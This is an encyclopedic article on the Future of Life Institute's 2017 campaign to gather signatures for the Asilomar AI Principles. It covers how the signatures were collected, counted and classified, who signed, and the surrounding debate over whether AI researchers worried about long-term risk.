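# The public endorsement campaign for the Asilomar AI Principles

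## The principles and the institute that published them

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, California, and invited anyone to sign the list as a whole. In the end 5,720 people did, of whom FLI classed 1,797 as AI or robotics researchers. The signers included leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI, and the AI work at Google and Facebook, as well as many professors.

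Most of the 23 statements deal with matters already familiar in 2017, such as privacy, safety standards and who gets the profits. Five deal with AI far more capable than any that existed then, and one of the five mentions existential risk. These five make the signatures interesting, because journalists and some well-known researchers had often said in the years before that nobody who built AI worried about such things. It is harder to settle how far the signatures are evidence against that claim, because that depends on the wording of the five statements and on what people in the field were already arguing about.

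Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and left open what hardware it would run on. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. His definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a disaster that left survivors could still qualify. Long-term AI risk means the possibility of catastrophic harm from future AI much more capable than that of 2017, as distinct from harms already occurring.

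### FLI and its two open letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. One of its five founders was Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had already helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England. The centre announced the launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The people who later collected the signatures had set out to reduce existential risk and wanted AI researchers to take it up, so they were not neutral pollsters. FLI was small at first, and another co-founder, Viktoriya Krakovna, coordinated the volunteers who did the work, according to the institute's *About us*.

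The Future of Life Institute's first big project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the purpose as finding research directions that would help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought the year before, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Sessions covered law, jobs, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. The institute kept journalists out and barred everyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people would talk freely.

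An open letter followed within days. Its signers recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems must do what people want them to do. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now carries 11,251 signatures. It had nearly 7,000 when the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, reprinted it.

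The letter was easy to sign because its text mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. A longer companion document discussed the possibility of losing control of very capable AI, as one research topic among many. Several newspapers and broadcasters nevertheless reported the letter as a warning of doom, and some of the people behind it protested. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had signed the letter and contributed to both documents. He said superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna told the same reporter that FLI had wanted to show the field as a community of responsible people. Days later, Elon Musk committed $10 million for FLI to hand out in research grants. Musk had also signed the letter, and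 he did think the worst outcomes might be beyond recovery.

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the second letter on 28 July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signers wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which they said were years away, not decades. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the main organisers of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others had signed at the launch. By mid-January 2016 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, and the total on FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has since reached 34,378. FLI hosted the list, checked the names and sorted them into "AI/Robotics researchers" and "other endorsers",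 the same two groups it used in 2017.

The institute had already collected signatures for the research letter and the weapons letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the Asilomar conference as the next step after the two letters. The principles have drawn about half as many signatures as the research letter and about a sixth as many as the weapons letter.

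### What the 23 principles contain

The principles came out of a conference at Asilomar on 5 to 8 January 2017. The programme, published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), included a whole afternoon on superintelligence. The organisers, from the Future of Life Institute, brought a draft list, which small groups of attendees reworked. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version of each principle. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that every principle they kept had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

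The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. Principles 1 to 5 come under "Research Issues". Number 5, for example, is that teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", make up more than half the list. A typical one is number 7: if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. The last part, "Longer-term Issues", consists of principles 19 to 23:

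- **19, Capability Caution.** "There being no consensus", people should not make strong assumptions about the upper limits of what future AI will be able to do.
- **20, Importance.** The arrival of advanced AI "could represent a profound change" in the whole story of life on this planet. People should plan for it and manage it with care and resources to match.
- **21, Risks.** People must plan for the risks that AI systems pose, and work to reduce them, with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". This holds especially for catastrophic or existential risks.
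- **22, Recursive Self-Improvement.** Strict safety and control measures must apply to AI systems whose designers intend them to improve or copy themselves repeatedly, where this could lead to a rapid increase in their quality or number.
- **23, Common Good.** Nobody should develop superintelligence except in the service of ethical ideals that are widely shared, and to benefit all of humanity, not a single state or organisation.

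None of these principles is a forecast. A reader can accept principle 19 without believing that superintelligence is possible, as long as they agree that the field has not settled on an upper limit to AI capabilities and that nobody should plan as if it had. Principle 20 uses the word "could", so it describes only a possibility. Principles 22 and 23 are conditional in effect because they set terms for systems that may never exist, and a person who expects no such systems can accept the terms without giving anything up.

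Principle 21 is the one that mentions existential risk, and its meaning depends mostly on the phrase "expected impact." In ordinary decision theory, the expected impact of a danger is its size multiplied by its probability. Suppose two researchers agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but one puts its chance at 10% and the other at 0.001%. Their figures for its expected impact differ by a factor of 10,000. Both can sign principle 21, but they will disagree greatly about how much work it requires.

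If the possible loss is large enough, however, even a tiny probability of it makes the expected loss large. Bostrom (2013) made this case about extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arguing that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. A signer who accepted that argument would read principle 21 as a call for a very large effort, while one who had never encountered it, or who thought the probability was zero, could read it as a platitude.

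### The claim that AI researchers were not worried

Until about 2014, people who raised long-term AI risk had an obvious weakness: hardly any of them seemed to work on AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander traced how the objection changed. Alexander recalled that around 2007, people who raised the risk were usually told to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in it. After Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and hundreds of other intellectuals publicly expressed concern, the response became that some academics and businesspeople might believe in it, but never real experts in the field.

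In January 2015 Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) assured readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" did not fear superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future. The same month Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humans "purely science fiction", as reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015). In May the technologist Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted four people who were: Littman, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

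Naam was right about Musk, Hawking and Gates. The other half of the claim, about what researchers themselves thought, rested on a handful of interviews. *Popular Science* had relied on LeCun, the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio, and the two founders of a start-up called Vicarious. All four appear among the prominent signers of FLI's 2015 research letter, as does Etzioni. Signing it was consistent with their views, because the letter didn't commit anyone to a fear of superintelligence. But journalists could cite the same people as evidence for either side, depending on which document they used.

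Researchers also had reasons to keep quiet, whatever they believed. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, meaning that inflated promises led to collapses in funding. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio said that talk of extreme danger could put off investors and students, and might even lead "crazy people" to target AI researchers.

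Alexander answered with a rival list of ten living researchers, most of them senior professors, plus the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher took the subject seriously. It is a weaker measure of how worried researchers were, because Alexander included anyone with strong views on either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control or understanding. At least one person on the list, the roboticist Hans Moravec, looked forward to robots replacing humanity. Alexander also thanked people from FLI for help with the post, so it was not fully independent of the institute.

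Alexander's more useful observation was that the supposed opponents also favoured some preparation. Asked to clarify, LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and set guidelines. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom reporters also liked to cite as a sceptic, thought that even a small chance justified some investment of time and effort. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to start work and nobody to panic, and that their real disagreement was over how soon the preparation had to begin. That seems broadly right for LeCun and Horvitz, but it is harder to reconcile with Littman's "science fiction" remark.

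By late 2016 two surveys had addressed the matter, but people disagreed over them. Etzioni had asked 193 fellows of the AAAI one question: when "we will achieve Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

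Russell, who had been one of the 80, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Russell disclosed having picked "more than 25 years" despite being worried. Etzioni had asked only about dates, not danger. Dafoe and Russell argued that a risk can be serious without being imminent, and that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They preferred Bostrom's survey of highly cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse for humanity. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about Etzioni's question. But as Alexander had already conceded, researchers who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer Bostrom's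 survey.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016, apologising for one jibe at Bostrom but standing by the rest. The Asilomar conference opened nine weeks later. Russell had written earlier that senior people in the field who had never shown concern in public were privately coming to think the issue very serious. An anonymous survey could not publicly identify them. The 2015 research letter had many signatories but did not mention existential risk. FLI was about to ask the same people to sign the principles, which mentioned it in number 21.

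## How the signatures were gathered, checked and counted

The first signatories were some of the people who had helped draft the principles. *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, Grebey's article for the website Inverse, quotes FLI as saying at the time that the finished list "was signed by those wishing to associate their name with the list". Signing was therefore separate from voting. A signature covered all 23 principles, whereas attendees could support some and reject others in the conference surveys.

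About 150 people took part in the conference, according to *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I*, an article from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, whose director was one of them. Even if every attendee signed, they would account for less than 3% of the final 5,720 signatures. Nearly everyone else signed without any say in the wording.

### From the web form to the published list

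The form is on the same page as the principles. It asks signers for their affiliation and any membership of professional bodies such as the AAAI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The answers give FLI limited help in deciding whether someone is an AI researcher. Most AAAI members are involved in AI, but the ACM and the IEEE cover all of computing and electrical engineering, so an IEEE member may well work in another field, such as power grid design.

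According to the Future of Life Institute's page for the full list of signers, every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by someone on the institute's "data vetting team". Email verification usually requires the signer to click on a link in a message, which shows that they control the address but doesn't confirm their identity. Catching impostors is presumably the human reviewer's job. The institute marks some names as "verified", either because its staff have been in direct contact with the person or because the person has declared online that they signed, while names without the mark have passed only the ordinary checks.

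There is no good evidence that all of these checks applied in 2017. The same explanation appears, word for word, with the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) lists of signers for the 2015 weapons letter and the research letter. FLI evidently wrote it once for the whole site, at an unknown date, so it is weak evidence of how staff handled signatures in February 2017. FLI did check the names on the weapons letter in some way, and it probably still checked names eighteen months later. But the list it displayed in 2018 included some people twice, so FLI either had no duplicate filter yet or had one that missed cases. A filter that compared only email addresses, for instance, would miss anyone who signed once with a work address and once with a personal one.

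FLI sorted each accepted name into one of two groups, AI/Robotics researchers or other endorsers, but the principles page does not define either group. Below the principles, FLI displays a selection of names from each group and links to a separate page meant to list every name. A script loads the displayed names when a visitor opens the page, so a saved copy can contain the totals but no names. This makes it hard to check who was on the list at a given date.

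The Future of Life Institute also gives an address for people who think their signature "has been added in error". This works well enough for famous people, because a reporter is likely to ask them about their signature, but someone less well known might never find out that their name was there.

### The launch date

FLI dates its article on the drafting of the principles 18 January 2017. In *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*, written for Newsweek on 31 January, Cuthbertson (2017) reported that the principles had been published the day before, a Monday. FLI's page for the principles now has the date 11 August 2017 at the top.

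The August date is certainly wrong as a launch date, since hundreds of people had signed by the end of January. Three other letters on the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page are also dated too late, by between six and fifteen months. The research letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January of that year that more than 70 scientists had already signed it. The weapons letter is dated 9 February 2016, but Russell and Walsh announced it in July 2015. The third letter, which supports a UN ban on nuclear weapons, is dated 19 June 2018, but FLI delivered it to the UN on 27 March 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The most likely explanation is that staff rebuilt or moved the pages on the listed dates.

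The 18 January date is harder to dismiss, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) may well have drafted or even posted a first version of the article that day. The present version must be later. It says the principles have "since become" one of the most influential sets of their kind, which nobody could have written ten days after the conference. It also lacks the sentence about signing that Grebey quoted, so FLI has rewritten the article at least once.

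The press coverage and the rush of signatures, however, both indicate that the public campaign began on 30 January 2017, although some of the attendees had probably signed before then. On that day the science journalist Alan Boyle wrote in *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (Boyle, 2017) that Musk had called attention to the principles "today". The piece introduced a longer story for GeekWire, a technology news site, which put the number of signers at more than 800. A day later the number had almost doubled. IIIM's date of "early February" is therefore a few days late.

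### How people heard about it

Musk's tweets were the most visible promotion on the first day, but he soon changed the subject and ended up endorsing the idea of building AI into devices that connect to the brain. Boyle's headline was about that idea, while Cuthbertson's headline in Newsweek was about Musk, Hawking and an arms race. Kirkpatrick (2017) shared the Newsweek story under the same title on Robohub, a robotics site, on 1 February. Newsweek did not lead with the principles about superintelligence. Many people who found the list through the press would have first seen it as a statement by celebrities or a statement about weapons.

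FLI and its allies also asked people directly to sign. On 31 January CSER, whose three founders had all spoken or sat on panels at Asilomar, suggested in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that its readers "consider signing". Two days later FLI invited its newsletter subscribers to join "the thousands of other researchers and concerned citizens" who had already signed. The newsletter linked to videos of the conference and to interviews with nine signers, most of them AI researchers.

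The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept adding to this material. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 15 interviews and more than a dozen articles, most about one principle each, where readers could leave comments. FLI told readers to "feel free to disagree", and moderators rejected comments that were rude, commercial or off topic. Critics could object to individual principles there, but their comments did not change anyone's signature or the signature count. FLI also had the principles translated into Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian.

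Some signers recruited others. One, who used the name Ceci, wrote to Liberationtech, a public mailing list hosted at Stanford University. Ceci said they had signed "yesterday" and invited everyone else to sign too. The message included a link, followed by the full text of all 23 principles. Many similar messages must have circulated on mailing lists and social media in 2017, and they would have reached people with every degree of connection to AI.

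The signatures can't show how popular the principles were among AI researchers, because nobody recorded how many researchers saw the list and decided against signing. Etzioni's survey, by contrast, went to a known number of people, though its question was flawed. Signers also acted in public, with the names of earlier signers and a running total on display. A doctoral student who noticed their supervisor on the list had a reason to sign that had little to do with the principles themselves.

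### The counts

All the published counts seem to come from FLI's running total, so agreement between two newspapers is better evidence of a figure's date than of its accuracy. The counts rose so quickly in the first week that reporters writing a day apart gave quite different numbers. CSER reported more than 1,500 signers on 31 January. Gizmodo Australia reported nearly 2,300, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. Grebey's article is undated, but its total of 892 researchers and 1,445 others is slightly higher, so it probably followed within hours or a day. The website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had signed, reported 2,515 on 3 February.

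FLI's page for the principles still has an old sentence listing 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others as signers, some way below the 5,720 shown on a counter. The sentence must be from before August 2018, when a post on a WIRED blog gave 1,273 and 2,541. It may be from around that spring, since *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature's resolution supporting the principles, gives a figure of more than 1,200 AI researchers "as of March 2018". The WIRED total of 3,814 also fits with FLI's announcement of 31 August, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which claimed more than 3,800 signers.

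The final split between researchers and other signatories comes from a second resolution in the California Legislature, *ACR 96* (2023), which gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. Its sponsors introduced it on 13 June 2023, according to the legislative record, so the total had reached 5,720 by then.

| Date | Source | AI/Robotics researchers | Other endorsers | Total | Researchers' share | Total as share of final 5,720 |
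|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2017 | GeekWire | not given | not given | over 800 | – | 14% |
| 31 January 2017 | CSER | not given | not given | over 1,500 | – | 26% |
| Early February 2017 | Gizmodo Australia | 880 | about 1,400 | nearly 2,300 | 38% | 40% |
| Early February 2017 | Grebey | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 | 38% | 41% |
| 3 February 2017 | Kurzweil's website | not given | not given | 2,515 | – | 44% |
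| Before August 2018 | Future of Life Institute, old text | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% | 62% |
| August 2018 | WIRED blog | 1,273 | 2,541 | 3,814 | 33% | 67% |
| By June 2023 | California Legislature | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% | 100% |

FLI received about 44% of all the signatures it ever counted in the first five days, at an average of about 500 a day. The average fell to a little more than two a day over the following eighteen months, and to about one a day between August 2018 and June 2023.

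Researchers signed earlier than other endorsers. Half of the final 1,797 researchers were on the list in the first week, compared with 37% of the others. Only about 27% of the people who signed after Grebey's count were researchers, so their share of the total fell from 38% to 31%.

The imbalance may have been greater at the beginning. Cuthbertson wrote that more than 700 AI and robotics researchers had signed, when the whole list had between GeekWire's 800 and CSER's 1,500 names. If that is right, researchers were at least 47% of the signers and perhaps far more, which would fit with FLI having approached them before it told the public. But Cuthbertson may instead have seen a total of 700 on the Monday and assumed that everyone on the list was a researcher. The other counts are compatible with both readings.

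The usually quoted figure of 1,797 researchers is too high to use as evidence about 2017. FLI had 892 in the first week and about 1,200 by the following spring. The other 500 to 600 joined the count later, in some cases perhaps years later, when AI was much more capable and the debate about its risks had changed. Around a thousand people whom FLI classed as AI or robotics researchers signed the principles within about a year of publication.

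It isn't clear when the later signatures came in. In October 2021 the lawyer Richard Stevens, a critic of the principles, still gave the count as 1,200 researchers and 2,500 others in *Asilomar AI Principles: Ethics to Guide a Top-Down Control Regime*. Those are the August 2018 figures, rounded down, so he may have copied an old number. If the count really had barely changed in three years, FLI added about 1,900 signatures between late 2021 and mid-2023. In March 2023 FLI published its much more famous letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and some of the people who came to sign it could have signed the principles as well. Or FLI may have worked through a backlog of unchecked names, in which case some of the apparent latecomers had signed years before.

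The total has apparently not changed since June 2023. It was still 5,720 more than two years later, although the form for adding names was still online. It seems unlikely that nobody tried to sign in that time, so FLI had probably stopped processing new signatures for the principles, and more than 5,720 people may have filled in the form.

### Errors in the lists

The list FLI displayed in 2018 has easy-to-find mistakes. It repeats some names, including Valmir Barbosa and Valerie Frissen. Several law professors appear as AI/Robotics researchers, while Ivan Bratko, a professor of AI, appears among the other endorsers.

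The repeated entries barely affect the count. Each adds one signature, and there are only a handful in a list of 3,814. Even if one entry in every fifty were a duplicate, far more than there appear to be, the final total would drop by only 114, to about 5,600.

Putting people in the wrong group doesn't affect the total, but it changes the number of researchers, which is the figure people care about. The law professors inflate that number and Bratko's case deflates it, so the errors partly cancel out. They may have arisen because FLI relied on what people entered in the form. A lawyer who studies AI regulation could claim in good faith to do AI research, and a reviewer checking several hundred names in a day would have little reason to object. Still, only an unusual amount of misfiling would change the number of researchers much. If one in ten of the 1,797 listed researchers belonged in the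 other group, and there were no errors in the other direction, the number of researchers would fall to about 1,617, or 28% of the signers instead of 31%. The true figure would be below 1,000 only if FLI had misfiled more than four in ten of them.

Those calculations assume that the displayed names are representative of the rest. Visitors saw the displayed names first, so FLI's staff presumably looked them over most carefully. If so, the error rate in the full list is at least as high.

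The label "AI or robotics researcher" is a bigger limitation than any of the mistakes, because FLI states no minimum experience or number of publications for it. A first-year doctoral student may count as much as the head of DeepMind. FLI's total of 1,797 could include anyone who worked in or near the field, and it doesn't show how senior they were.

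## Who signed from companies, universities and public life

The best record of the names dates from August 2018, when the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling copied FLI's displayed list onto his WIRED blog, Beyond the Beyond. FLI had chosen which names to display and had an interest in choosing impressive ones. The list is therefore a good guide to the leading signers but doesn't represent the other few thousand well, many of whom may have been students, engineers or interested members of the public.

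Some of the signatures have evidence beyond the displayed list. The Future of Life Institute quoted nine signers in its article on how the principles came about, and its announcement of 31 August 2018 mentions eleven. Only Bengio appears in both. For many others the displayed list is the main evidence, which is probably enough for people as prominent as LeCun.

### Company researchers and executives

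At least one senior person from each of six organisations that led AI research in 2017 signed the principles. Conn's conference programme and photo captions show which of these people had also been at Asilomar.

| Organisation | Signer | Role in early 2017 | At the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive | Yes |
| DeepMind | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief scientist | Yes |
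| DeepMind | Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and head of applied AI | Yes |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and research director | Yes |
| OpenAI | Ian Goodfellow | Research scientist | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-chair; also president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups | Yes |
| OpenAI | Elon Musk | Co-chair; also chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | Yes |
| Google | Jeff Dean | Senior fellow and head of the Google Brain research team | Not named |
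| Google | Peter Norvig | Director of research | Yes |
| Google | Ray Kurzweil | A director of engineering | Yes |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun | Director of AI research; also a professor at New York University | Yes |
| IBM | Guruduth Banavar | Vice-president and chief science officer for cognitive computing | Yes |
| IBM | Francesca Rossi | Research scientist, on leave from a professorship at Padua | Yes |
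| IBM | Grady Booch | IBM Fellow and chief scientist for software engineering | Not named |
| Apple | Tom Gruber | Head of advanced development for the voice assistant Siri, which he co-founded | Yes |

All three of DeepMind's founders signed the principles. So did both co-chairs and the research director of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old.

FLI listed Sutskever and Goodfellow among the AI/Robotics researchers, and Altman and Musk among the other endorsers. This is fair, since neither Altman nor Musk did AI research, but the count of researchers therefore leaves out two of the people with the most power over what OpenAI did. The first group is useful for learning what experts believed, but checking whether the people in charge of AI laboratories had taken a public position requires names from both groups.

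Three of the signers, Dean, Norvig and Kurzweil, worked at Google. Dean had designed much of the company's computing infrastructure, and Norvig had written the standard AI textbook with Russell. Kurzweil was best known to the public as a futurist, and GeekWire mentioned in its report on the principles that he had said machine intelligence could set off a technological singularity in the 2040s. Booch, at IBM, was known more for his work in software design than in AI.

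Microsoft and Amazon were less well represented among the signatories. GeekWire is based in Seattle, near both companies, so its reporter had reason to look for local names. The story gives two, Ho John Lee of Microsoft and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and mentions nobody from Amazon. Microsoft was better represented at the conference, where Horvitz sat on the organising committee and the researcher Kate Crawford spoke on a panel about law, but taking part did not mean signing the principles.

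In its August 2018 announcement, FLI claimed endorsements from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. It apparently included Apple because Gruber had signed. It did not mention Microsoft, Amazon or IBM, although an IBM vice-president was on the list of signatories.

Thirteen of the fifteen people in the table had been at Asilomar. Dean or Booch could have been there too, because the captions have gaps (Hassabis gave a talk, yet he appears neither in the group photograph nor among the people listed as missing from it). Most of the company signers had spent a weekend with the people arguing over the wording and had the chance to vote on it, so it is hard to believe that they signed without noticing the longer-term principles. They were also FLI's guests, and some of them may have found it awkward not to sign principles that had each won the support of at least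 90% of attendees.

### Whether anyone signed for a company

Nobody appears to have signed on behalf of an employer. On its page for the principles, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invites visitors to add "your own signature", and both of the groups into which it sorted the signers consist of people. In its 2018 announcement, FLI credited the endorsement to "AI research leaders at" the five companies, not to the companies themselves. FLI would surely have announced it if Google or Facebook had formally adopted the principles, since that would have been much bigger news than a signature from one of their scientists.

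In *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical article about the Asilomar process, Blue and Hogan (2024) wrote that thousands of "individuals and organizations" had adopted and signed the principles, but they did not name an organisation. They may have been thinking of the California Legislature, which FLI counted among the endorsers after the 2018 resolution. The reference to organisations may also be a mistake, since the article says that more than 1,000 people attended the conference, about seven times the usual figure.

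The California case shows that an organisation's endorsement involves a decision by a body with the authority to speak for its members. Companies could make such decisions about AI too. In September 2016, four months before the principles came out, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft jointly announced a nonprofit to "advance public understanding" of AI (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Amazon and Microsoft were full partners. A company with few names on FLI's list was therefore not necessarily ignoring AI.

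Many of the principles also concern matters that a researcher can't settle. Principle 12 is that people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. LeCun could agree with this, but he did not set Facebook's policy on personal data. Principle 15 is that the prosperity created by AI should benefit all of humanity, but Gruber could not promise that Apple's profits would do so.

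Dean and Norvig of Google had both signed principle 18, against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Hundreds of academics still signed a letter in the spring of 2018 demanding that Google stop developing military technology. Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School in New York who had been at Asilomar, co-wrote the letter. Google then issued its own AI principles. *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, an extract from a news story posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, quotes Asaro calling the pledge on weapons by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "really strong". He was less happy with the company's promise about surveillance because it relied on international norms, which vary so much around the world.

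Part of the explanation is that the letter went further than principle 18, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. But only Google could decide which contracts it would accept, and critics like Asaro needed a text from the company to argue about what it had promised, which Dean's and Norvig's signatures did not provide.

Personal signatures may still have had some bearing on companies. Hassabis ran DeepMind. The signers at OpenAI held its top positions, and probably no one would have overruled them if they had decided to follow the principles. Social norms could also have an effect, as the philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended the conference, argued to Gizmodo Australia. He said that the United States never signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abides by it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would have severe political and economic consequences. In the same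 way, a laboratory might come to follow principles that it had never formally adopted.

However, Lin's example depends on those consequences. Most of the world's governments backed the landmine treaty. In 2017 a company that broke one of the Asilomar principles risked little more than some embarrassment for any employees who had signed. As Gizmodo noted, developers could violate the recommendations "and face no consequences".

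In Newsweek on 31 January 2017, Cuthbertson reported that Musk worried about Google more than any other AI developer and that Bostrom thought Google was leading the race to human-level AI. He wrote that both men would therefore be pleased that Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had pledged his support. But Hassabis ran one subsidiary and could not speak for the parent company. Cuthbertson added that DeepMind had worked with FLI on an "off switch" for rogue AI. The paper on the switch was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has a similar name to FLI but is a different organisation.

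Each signature was a personal endorsement, not a commitment by the signer's employer, so it still applied when the signer changed jobs. Goodfellow, famous for inventing a method of generating realistic images, left OpenAI for Google in March 2017, within weeks of the launch.

### The uncertainty over Dario Amodei

Some online accounts of the principles list Dario Amodei among the signers. His inclusion attracts attention now because he runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. In January 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

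He was certainly at Asilomar. The programme lists him as giving a short talk at the workshop before the main conference and sitting on a panel about what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. On the Saturday he joined another panel, on what researchers could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. But the programme is not evidence that he signed, and the list displayed in 2018 does not include him.

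The claim that Amodei signed seems to be recent. A copy of the online encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, labelled March 2026, lists neither him nor Eliezer Yudkowsky among the notable signers, but a later version lists both. An editor must have added them more than nine years after the principles came out. Yudkowsky is on the displayed list, so the editor was right about him. The editor may have found both names on FLI's full list, or could have assumed that a prominent speaker must have signed.

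Amodei's absence from the displayed list is only weak evidence against the claim that he signed, because FLI displayed a selection and he was much less famous then. Still, the selection included many people who were less prominent in AI than he was. It would not be surprising if he had signed, given his interests and how many of his colleagues did, but his signature remains unconfirmed. Even if confirmed, it would be the signature of an OpenAI researcher and would not be evidence about Anthropic.

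### Professors

The university signers included several people whose work most AI students would have studied in their first year. Among them were Russell, at Berkeley, and Nils Nilsson, a retired Stanford professor who had written earlier textbooks, helped build one of the first mobile robots that could plan its own actions, and served as president of the AAAI. Andrew Barto, retired from the University of Massachusetts, had developed much of reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton, and the two had written the main textbook on it.

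Others were prominent in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Bengio headed a large institute at the University of Montreal and was a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most of the decade's progress. Michael Jordan of Berkeley was among the most influential researchers in statistical machine learning. Bernhard Schölkopf was a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, and Zoubin Ghahramani was a professor at Cambridge who worked on how machines should handle uncertainty. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT worked on robots that plan and learn, and had founded the field's leading free journal.

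Of these eight, only Russell and Bengio appear in the conference programme or the photo captions, whereas most of the company signers do. The other six seem to have signed a text they had no part in writing. They had not heard the discussions at Asilomar, so they may have read a phrase like "expected impact" differently from its drafters. But they also had not spent a weekend as FLI's guests, so they may have felt less obliged to sign.

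Many of the best-known signers had close ties to FLI. Russell, Norvig and Rossi were on the conference's organising committee, and Musk and Tallinn helped pay for the event. Russell, Rossi and another signer, Stefano Ermon of Stanford, gave talks there as winners of FLI research grants. Blue and Hogan list Musk, Russell and Hawking among FLI's advisers.

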